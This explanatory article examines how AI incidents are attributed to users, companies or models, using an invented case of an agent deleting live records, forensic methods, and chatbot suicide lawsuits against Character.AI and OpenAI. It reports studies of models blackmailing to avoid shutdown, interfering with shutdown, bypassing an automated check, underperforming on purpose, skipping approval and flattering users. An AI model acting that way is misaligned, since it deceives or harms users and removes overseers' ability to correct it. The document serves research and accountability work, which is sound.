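# Attributing AI incidents to users, bad actors and companies rather than AI systems

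## What it means to say who or what caused an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes this definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. An attribution is a statement of who or what caused such an event, or who must answer for it. Attributions have become harder to get right since companies began to deploy AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a terminal, a browser or an email account and choose their own steps towards a goal. When a person's request leads to harm, one of the steps in between may now be a choice that no person made.

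In an invented case, a firm that hosts databases for small businesses gives a coding agent an administrator's credentials. An engineer asks the agent to delete old test copies before a migration that evening. Its standing instructions require it to ask before deleting anything that belongs to a customer. Twenty minutes later, the agent deletes a dental practice's live appointment records. This also destroys the only backup, which is on the same disk.

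The dental practice will ask who is liable for the loss. Its contract is with the hosting firm, so the firm probably pays, even if it later recovers money from the agent's developer. A lawyer might also look for a design defect, which in product liability law is a design flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous. The firm's security staff will ask what made the deletion possible, and they will find two enabling conditions, the administrator's credentials and the badly placed backup. These conditions allowed the harmful action but don't explain why the model took it.

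The agent could have deleted any record on the system or none, so we still need to explain why it deleted these ones without asking. Two different explanations fit the facts so far. Somebody may have given the live database a name ending in "test", and the agent mistook it for a copy. Or the agent may have worked out that the database was live, noted that it ought to ask, seen that the engineer had gone offline, and gone ahead to finish before the migration. The commands, permissions and damage would be the same in either case.

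Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. The firm can owe compensation, the credentials can be far too broad, and the model can have ignored a rule it understood, all in the same twenty minutes. People can mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. "The cause was an account with excessive permissions" correctly identifies an enabling condition, but many readers will take it to mean that the model behaved normally. Customers who read "The AI ignored its instructions" may conclude that the firm could not have prevented the loss, even if the statement is true of the model. This confusion has practical consequences. Narrower credentials would have protected the dental records whether or not the model ignored its instructions, but narrowing them would not help the developer learn whether the same model will skip the same approval step at the next firm.

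Accident investigators in other industries have long traced chains of causes, and Ezell and colleagues apply this approach to AI agents. Their framework includes system factors (training data, learning methods, the developer's system prompt), contextual factors (the task, the tools, including excessive access to them, and the information the agent encounters) and cognitive errors, which are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but it results from the system and its context. In one of their examples, malicious text on a web page leads an agent to send a user's private data to a third party. The text and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads are both causes, and a different party can fix each one.

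### Misuse, mistake and misalignment

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They add structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, and which could not have been prevented by changing only one of them. They also warn that these categories overlap; for example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious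 person to help it steal its own weights.

That scheme has no separate category for misconfiguration (a wrong setting, such as overly broad permissions or an open network path), because misconfiguration describes a condition and not anyone's intent. It has no separate category for a careless company either. Commenters on the forum post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* also noticed that negligent but unintended harm falls somewhere between "accident" and "misuse", and that the word "structural" can suggest that nobody in particular did wrong. One commenter argued that "accident" doesn't suggest this, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

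Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, asked whether to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. For incidents that have already happened, the two terms are still of some use, provided nobody treats them as alternatives, because a finding of misuse does not settle what went wrong with the model. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, use the term "harmful compliance" for cases in which a model carries out a user's harmful request. Even in these cases, where a human is obviously culpable, they ask whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and carried on.

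Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot promptly notice or stop it. Shah and colleagues place one form of it under misalignment, but it requires no particular motive. A confused agent that deletes records all night while the staff sleep is out of control. An agent whose operator halts it at the first command is not out of control, even if it was defiant. A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger. Whether the dental records incident counts as one depends heavily on which of the two stories is true. If the agent misread a label, the incident mostly shows a need for better labels and backups. If it knowingly skipped the approval step, the same tendency could do far more damage in an agent with more access.

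### How the definition changes the count

In the strict usage, misalignment requires knowledge. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and proceeded anyway. Shah and colleagues also require knowledge, but they define it broadly enough to include a bias that the model has absorbed as a kind of instinct, and cases in which training has taught the model to believe sincerely that the developer is wrong and the harmful action good. They also judge actions against the developer's intent rather than the user's, and the two standards conflict whenever a user asks for something that the developer forbids.

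The looser usage of "alignment failure" covers any trained-in tendency that the model's makers did not want. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the company's explanation was that several training changes had looked beneficial individually but may have done harm in combination. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, so this was an alignment failure in the looser sense, which doesn't require showing that the model knew anything. Under the forum post's definition, it is hard even to say which action to examine.

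The number of incidents that count as misalignment depends on how the word is defined. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each one for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, which METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) illustrates with lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing methods that lower the risk of discovery. All 44 count as misalignment if a clear conflict with the user's intention is enough, but only 25 count if the incident must involve both overreach and deception. A looser definition would add the GPT-4o update and much else that METR does not set out to collect. Because METR has to judge whether the agent acted knowingly, each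 score already contains a judgement about motive, and a reader who wanted experimental proof of knowledge might accept fewer than 25. A company and an outside critic using different definitions can therefore both be truthful when the company reports no misalignment in an incident and the critic calls it an alignment failure.

### How investigators tell a mistake from misalignment

Researchers have begun to call this work model forensics. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted, then change its environment to test them. There is no record of a model's true motive to check the result against, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement among independent experiments.

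An investigator would start with the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before it acts. In the invented case, they would look there for a sentence showing that the agent knew the database was live. Such a sentence would be strong evidence but not proof, since the chain of thought may not fully reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues therefore treat it cautiously and consider it alongside what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had and what it did in similar runs.

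In resampling, investigators restart the agent many times from a chosen point in the transcript and let it continue. If it deletes the records in 90 out of 100 continuations, the deletion was not due to chance. By starting from earlier and earlier points, investigators can find the turn at which the deletion became likely, which may be when the agent read the misleading name or when it saw the engineer go offline. They can also change the information the agent sees before restarting it, for instance by adding a plain statement that the database is live.

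The third method is to change one fact at a time and measure the difference. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding warnings to the email. The rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, so that material triggered the warnings. Removing only the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%. Removing the legal worries or the risk to investors had a much smaller effect, and the rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together.

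Some of the other results show that a simpler test could easily have been misleading. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only after other factors were removed. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when it was writing to the board and in 11% when it was writing to landlords. A purely ethical motive would predict more similar rates. In its own justifications, the model endorsed many motives at once, and the one it cited most often was not the one with the largest measured effect.

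To meet the strict definition, an AI system must act intentionally and also know that it is committing a violation. The forum post describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, had a small coding task and an automatic check that blocked its work until it fixed a large number of old errors. It found a way around the check in 13% of runs, and did so less often when there were fewer errors, as one would expect of a model avoiding effort. When the researchers asked it what somebody else should do in that position, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had not misread the task. They then let it choose how widely a reviewer would look, reasoning that a model with something to hide would pick the narrow review. It did not pick the narrow review more often after cheating. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence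 of misalignment. They added that they could easily be wrong, since the model might have suspected a test or failed to understand the choice.

Finding the cause of an incident depends on being able to recreate it. Investigators need the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and even then the agent may have used live outside services that nobody can restore. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack the chain of thought, so the people best placed to study a model's motive often work at the company responsible for it. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for investigations that independent researchers would lead or at least review. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators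 to have access to the models themselves and complete transcripts, and to be able to interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and by then people will usually have accepted the first public explanation.

Tools that read a model's internal activity have not yet removed the difficulty. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that AI investigators with such tools predicted the effect of prompt edits no better than investigators that only read the transcript. Capable models will probably increase the difficulty, because a model that was working against its users would tend to act where an innocent explanation was available. Motives may also be the wrong way to describe what a model does. The forum post raises the possibility that one part of a network drives an action while another part represents disapproval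 of it, in which case "did the model know?" has no clear answer.

### Alarming behaviour with ordinary explanations

The forum post lists ten cases in which closer study of worrying behaviour produced a benign explanation. The cases were chosen to make that point, so they don't show how often closer study produces such an explanation. Individual cases are still instructive, partly because "benign" means several different things across them.

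The best known example is a blackmail test in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which put 16 models from several companies through simulated office scenarios. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a person to prevent its own shutdown in 96% of runs. Hopman and colleagues later removed an instruction telling the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without it, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate. These findings weaken the natural reading that the model resorted to blackmail out of self-preservation.

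These results greatly weaken the claim that the model was trying to preserve itself, but they are much weaker evidence that it acted by mistake. An 18% rate of blackmail without the nudge is still high, and a model can know what it is doing even when a prompt pushes it towards an action. Anthropic reported that the models acknowledged the ethical constraints and went ahead. Some of those runs could still count as misalignment on the strict definition, with a motive other than survival.

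The evidence for confusion is stronger in the case of shutdown resistance. In Palisade Research's experiment, a model works through maths problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will shut it down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* ran a version with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each wording, and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem. With no advance warning, the model complied 7% of the time. When the prompt said beforehand that the model must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When the prompt also said that this instruction took precedence over all others, compliance was 100%, and stayed there when the researchers told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. They concluded that the experiment was evidence of accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends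 harm, and not of a model with its own agenda.

Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covered more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. DeepMind had already found Palisade's clearer prompts less effective than its own when it tested them in its setup, so wording explains part of the gap between the two teams' results. Both teams describe the models as trying to finish the task, and neither puts much weight on a survival instinct. People still disagree about how reassuring that is. One commenter under DeepMind's post objected that a model which works out that avoiding shutdown serves its task is reasoning exactly as safety researchers fear, and that nobody can write a prompt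 against every such conclusion in advance. Another replied that reasoning about one task in one situation is no evidence of a general drive. The 97% figure partly supports the objection, because ambiguity is a weaker excuse when a model has been explicitly told not to interfere.

Benign explanations can also be premature. When DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a test, Aditya and Gerson attributed this almost entirely to the models' confusion about what the user wanted. A commenter on *Why did my model do that* disagreed strongly about o3 and pointed to an earlier study that varied the setup more thoroughly, including the consequences the model faced.

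### The nearest human, and the computer

Most attributions appear long before anyone has done work of this kind. An MIT Technology Review article about the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish distinguished who deserves the blame for an automated system's failure from who gets it. Elish (2019) studied who gets it in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having limited control over what the system did, and the technology keeps its reputation.

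One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, and video showed her glancing down before the impact. Soon afterwards the police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Two months later federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

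Formal rules can have the same effect. Elish also examined the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot handed control to the pilots after ice blocked the speed sensors. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. The rules did not cover the interaction between pilots and software, so on paper only the pilots could have malfunctioned. A statement that an AI agent "acted within its permissions" can similarly leave the engineer who set the permissions as the only one who failed.

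The opposite worry, that people will blame the machine instead of the humans responsible for it, is older. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 named "blaming the computer" as one of four barriers to accountability for software. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and a New York Times headline attributed the error to a "Computer Mistake". Elish says the technicians did not become a crumple zone partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became public. Yet Nissenbaum used the same accidents to show how the involvement of many programmers and executives can make it hard to see what each of them is responsible for. If the hosting firm announced that its agent had gone rogue, that might be accurate, but it would still draw attention away from the manager who approved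 the administrator's credentials and the developer that trained the model.

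## Chatbot deaths in court: design defect, user misuse or training failure

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of conversations on Character.AI, an app in which users chat with AI-generated characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after about seven months of using OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both families sued, and dozens of similar suits have followed. The alleged harm came from what the chatbots wrote to the teenagers, whereas the agent in the invented database case had credentials and deleted data. The families blame the companies' design choices, and OpenAI has blamed Adam's misuse of its product. Training may also have given the models a tendency their developers did not want, but this explanation has played little part in the lawsuits because neither side has much to gain from arguing it.

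### What a product liability claim has to prove

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it took reasonable care. The plaintiff has to show that the thing is a product, that it was defective when it left the manufacturer's control, and that the defect caused the injury. Judge Anne Conway noted in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, that the plaintiff need not prove the manufacturer knew of the defect. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, so what its staff knew and did matters a great deal.

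California law has two tests for a defective design, and Adam Raine's parents rely on both in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The Raines argue that no reasonable consumer expects a chatbot to become a child's trusted confidant and then give the child instructions for self-harm. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff using this test has needed to show only that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweighed the dangers. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, and whether a safer design was feasible. The Raines say a safer design was feasible because ChatGPT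 already refused to reproduce copyrighted books.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the defect was a substantial factor in the death, though it need not be the only one. This matters in suicide cases, where a defendant can nearly always point to another possible cause in the person's life.

None of these elements concerns the product's state of mind, so a jury could find a design defect in a chatbot without hearing any evidence on whether the model recognised the danger or why it answered as it did.

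A suit must also name a defendant that can receive court papers, instruct lawyers and pay damages. The defendant must be a person or an organisation that the law treats as one, and a model is neither. Conway observed in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and that the Bill of Rights therefore does not protect it. Her footnote was about constitutional rights, not about who can be sued, but a chatbot lacks legal personality in either context. Legislatures could change this, and admiralty law has long let claimants sue a ship.

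Companies are currently the defendants even when plaintiffs allege that models acted alone. In November 2026 four advocacy groups filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They allege that AI agents escaped supposedly protected environments and attacked outside systems without human intervention, and they use the phrase "loss of control". Plaintiffs have to name parties that can be sued, so a list of defendants is very little evidence of what they believe went wrong inside a model.

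### Garcia and the line between an app and its words

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the founders had built a similar model. According to her complaint, Sewell talked mostly with characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his troubles. His parents confiscated his phone. On the day he found it, he exchanged affectionate messages with one of the characters about coming home to her, moments before he died.

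The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then give a remedy. Her order of 21 May 2025 let most of the claims go ahead, including claims that Google was liable as a component maker and for aiding and abetting. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. On negligence, she held that by releasing the app the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

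The companies had argued that product liability law did not apply because Character.AI was a service. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and they have rejected claims that a video game or Dungeons & Dragons literature was a defective product. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the driver's app for being distracting. The trial court there held that the app was a product because the claim arose from how the app worked, not from any idea it expressed. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected to the app's design, alleging that it did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as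 the claims arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it.

Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A missing age check is what the first section called an enabling condition. It helps explain how a 14-year-old came to be talking to the character, but not the character's replies. The ruling gives plaintiffs good reason to build their cases on such conditions, because the more a claim depends on the chatbot's words, the closer it comes to the ideas and expressions that courts exclude from product liability. But an alignment failure in a chatbot would show up in its words. Conway did leave some room for claims about the model, since she accepted its human-like nature as an alleged defect when she considered Google's liability.

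Nobody established why the character answered as it did in that last exchange, and Garcia's claims did not depend on the reason. The model may have treated "coming home" as part of the romantic story that Sewell was telling with it. That would make the reply a mistake, although giving a lonely 14-year-old access to such a model could still be a serious design defect.

Conway's other main ruling was on the defendants' argument that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because the characters' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She relied on a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett wrote that when a platform programs an algorithm to remove posts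 supporting a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human's expressive choice, but that if the platform asks a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that any human has chosen which opinions to exclude. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

Her two rulings are consistent, though odd together. She accepted for product liability purposes that the harm could be traced to choices people made about the app, but doubted for free speech purposes that any person had chosen the sentences. Alignment researchers similarly describe language models as systems whose developers choose the training but not each resulting behaviour.

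The free-speech organisation FIRE, on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called the analysis in the speech ruling cursory, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* described it as a "punt". The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins of this kind could give plaintiffs false hope. These critics are right that the order settled little, because it bound no other court and left the speech question open for later in the case.

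The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence. The newsletter writer scenarica points out in *the warning label* that the settlement, part of a package across four states, also came before any appellate court could examine the doctrine. *Garcia* therefore produced an influential ruling on what a family may allege, but no finding on what caused Sewell's death.

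### What the Raines allege

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine filed suit in San Francisco against several OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* contains seven claims. Two are strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn, and two more allege the same faults as negligence. The fifth alleges unlawful and unfair business practices. The last two are a wrongful death claim for the parents' own loss and a survival action, which seeks what their son Adam could have claimed had he lived.

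The conversations began with homework in September 2024. Over the following months, the parents allege, ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans and offered to draft a suicide note. They trace this to five features of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time:

- a memory that stored intimate details and was on by default
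- human-like expressions of empathy
- heightened sycophancy, meaning flattery and uncritical agreement
- replies that invited the user to keep talking
- constant availability

By their account, the number of messages between Adam and the chatbot eventually passed 650 a day.

The Raines also list safeguards that OpenAI left out. Its moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or notified his parents. OpenAI's written rules for the model, the Model Spec, required it to refuse requests about self-harm. According to the Raines, the same rules required it to "assume best intentions" and barred it from asking users what they meant, so it could hardly work out which requests to refuse. They blame this conflict on a rushed launch, saying that Altman moved the date to 13 May 2024 to get ahead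 of a Google event and that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week.

The Raines' most informative allegation is that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it had built the product for long conversations. They infer this from results OpenAI published when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In those results, GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-question tests, but 73.5% of the time in conversations of several turns.

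They call Adam's death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate design choices, and they say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". This description suggests that the death was not due to an alignment failure, a term that even in its looser sense covers only tendencies a model's makers did not want. If OpenAI wanted a chatbot that kept users talking by validating everything they said, then a chatbot that did so was working as intended, and the fault lay entirely with the people who intended it.

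The Raines' lawyers had sound reasons for putting it this way. A defect that nobody foresaw would still support strict liability for the design, but it would weaken the negligence claims, which depend on foreseeable harm. It would badly weaken the request for punitive damages, which rests on an alleged conscious disregard for children's safety, and make Altman's personal role harder to argue. The wording is therefore much better evidence of what a plaintiff in California needs to prove than of why GPT-4o behaved as it did.

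Some of the facts the parents cite fit a glitch better than a deliberate design choice. Under the Model Spec, the model was supposed to refuse, but in the long test conversations it failed to do so about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's moderation software gave a self-harm risk score of 0% to the last image Adam uploaded on the night he died. It is hard to see why a company would design either result deliberately. But a company can choose to test too little and then be surprised by what it has released, and the Raines' evidence on testing suggests this is at least part of what happened.

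### OpenAI's misuse defence

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that his misuse and unauthorised, unintended or unforeseeable use of the product had caused or contributed to any harm. Its terms of use require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, and they forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting round its safety measures. OpenAI said Adam had broken these terms. It said that he'd had significant risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and trusted people. It also said the parents had quoted selectively from the chats, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

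Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam, who had used ChatGPT as it was programmed to be used. He said the company had ignored the rushed testing and two changes to the Model Spec that, on the family's account, had told the model to stay in conversations about self-harm. He also said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

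Some parts of this defence are stronger than others. Misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, and a distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot is easy to foresee. The Raines quote Altman as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". A breach of the terms of use adds little to the defence, because a company that knows its customers break a rule can foresee that they will keep breaking it. The evidence of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is stronger because it bears on causation. It could persuade a jury that ChatGPT was not a substantial factor in his death, or that OpenAI should bear only part of the loss. But it also supports his parents' claim that Adam was the sort of user who most needed a safer design.

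OpenAI offers the more than 100 referrals as proof that the safeguards worked. The Raines say that ChatGPT would sometimes add perfunctory crisis resources and then supply the information anyway. If both accounts are accurate, the model repeatedly gave a response suited to a suicidal user, then continued a conversation that such a user should not have. The referrals are some evidence that the model recognised the harm, which bears on the question Lynch and colleagues raise about harmful compliance. OpenAI does not want to present them as evidence that its model knew what it was doing, and the parents don't need to because their claim is about what OpenAI knew.

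Adam's case only superficially fits Shah and colleagues' category of misuse, because the category was made for people who use a system against others. Applying it to a 16-year-old who harmed himself holds the victim responsible, similar to how the nearest human gets the blame in Elish's crumple zone.

### The later suits

In November 2025 two law firms filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California and asked the courts to manage them together with the Raines' case. One suit concerned Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) used his family's suit to introduce corporate clients to the new product liability theories. The request for coordination, which accompanies the court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), repeats the Raines' list of harmful features almost word for word, and within three months the Raines' description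 of the problem had become the standard one.

On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California coordinated the Raines' case with eleven others, a step that OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The court also stayed all twelve cases until a judge was assigned, and the stay barred motions over discovery, the process in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Judge Ethan Schulman, who now has the cases, approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, as Focal News reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date or ruling on the merits of the Raines' case had been reported by then. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, an argument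 that Conway only partly rejected in *Garcia*. If OpenAI won on that point, the families would still have their negligence claims. In California's coordinated litigation over social media, a judge held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue.

One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a character like his was bound to suffer. The family alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. The conversations took place in spring 2026, long after GPT-4o's best-known problems, so if the allegations are true, a later version of ChatGPT had similar problems.

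Other suits involve harm to third parties. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions about her, and its suit is among the coordinated cases. Unusually, the killer's own estate also blames OpenAI and is suing it separately in federal court. A judge refused to dismiss or pause that case in April 2026, as The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

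After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, seven families sued OpenAI for negligence and for supplying a defective ChatGPT. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not report it to the authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) describes further suits, which allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this. Edelson, who also represents these families, said the lives lost were "all based on decisions made by people at OpenAI". If the allegation is true, the failure to report was a human one, and studying the model would not explain it. The families' separate claim that ChatGPT was defective does concern the model's behaviour, but it has received less attention.

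OpenAI's defence in these cases is that it could not have known. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it had no way to know what the gunman planned and no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In an October 2026 suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. This case looks more like bad medical advice than emotional dependency.

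State governments have also sued, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened its own inquiries. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated suits by eight state attorneys general, with many claims that echo earlier ones against the social media company Meta. The comparison with social media comes naturally to lawyers who have just fought those cases, but it assumes that harmful behavior can be traced to a measure the engineers chose. That is usually a fair assumption for a social media feed, which ranks posts by such a measure, but a language model can learn things that no one chose to measure.

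### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

OpenAI has described one case of such learning in detail. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, and users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May). It said that the model had flattered users and had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

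The explanation depends on how OpenAI trains its chat models. After a model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers, the company has it write responses to prompts. Reward signals score each response. One signal might measure correctness and another whether the response follows the Model Spec. The company decides how much each signal counts, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever kinds of response raise the total score.

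The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the memory feature could worsen the effect in some cases. Its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

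Independent research suggests that any developer who trains a model on human approval runs some risk of rewarding agreement. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people, and models trained to predict human preferences, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update. In the sycophancy section of their lawsuit, his parents quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission, posted on 29 April, describes a version Adam never used. Earlier versions plausibly had a milder form of the same problem. Altman wrote on 27 April that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and one of those may have been the version Adam used in his final weeks. But OpenAI's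 detailed account covers only the April release, and it does not show that the thumbs-up signal shaped any answer Adam received. It can't explain Mathias Habib's conversations a year later, and it doesn't apply to Sewell Setzer, who was using another company's model in 2023 and 2024.

A different admission fits Adam's case better. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. This is consistent with the fall from 100% to 73.5% in the tests. Such degradation would also help explain how the chatbot could refer Adam to help more than 100 times and still behave as his parents describe.

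### Alignment failure, or what the company asked for

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, has argued that Adam's death should be read as a warning about alignment. He told the *Guardian* in September 2025 that the model's creators did not intend it to drive a teenager to suicide, but that training it for something else produced this behaviour too. He thinks a similar gap between what developers intend and what a model does would be catastrophic in a much more intelligent system.

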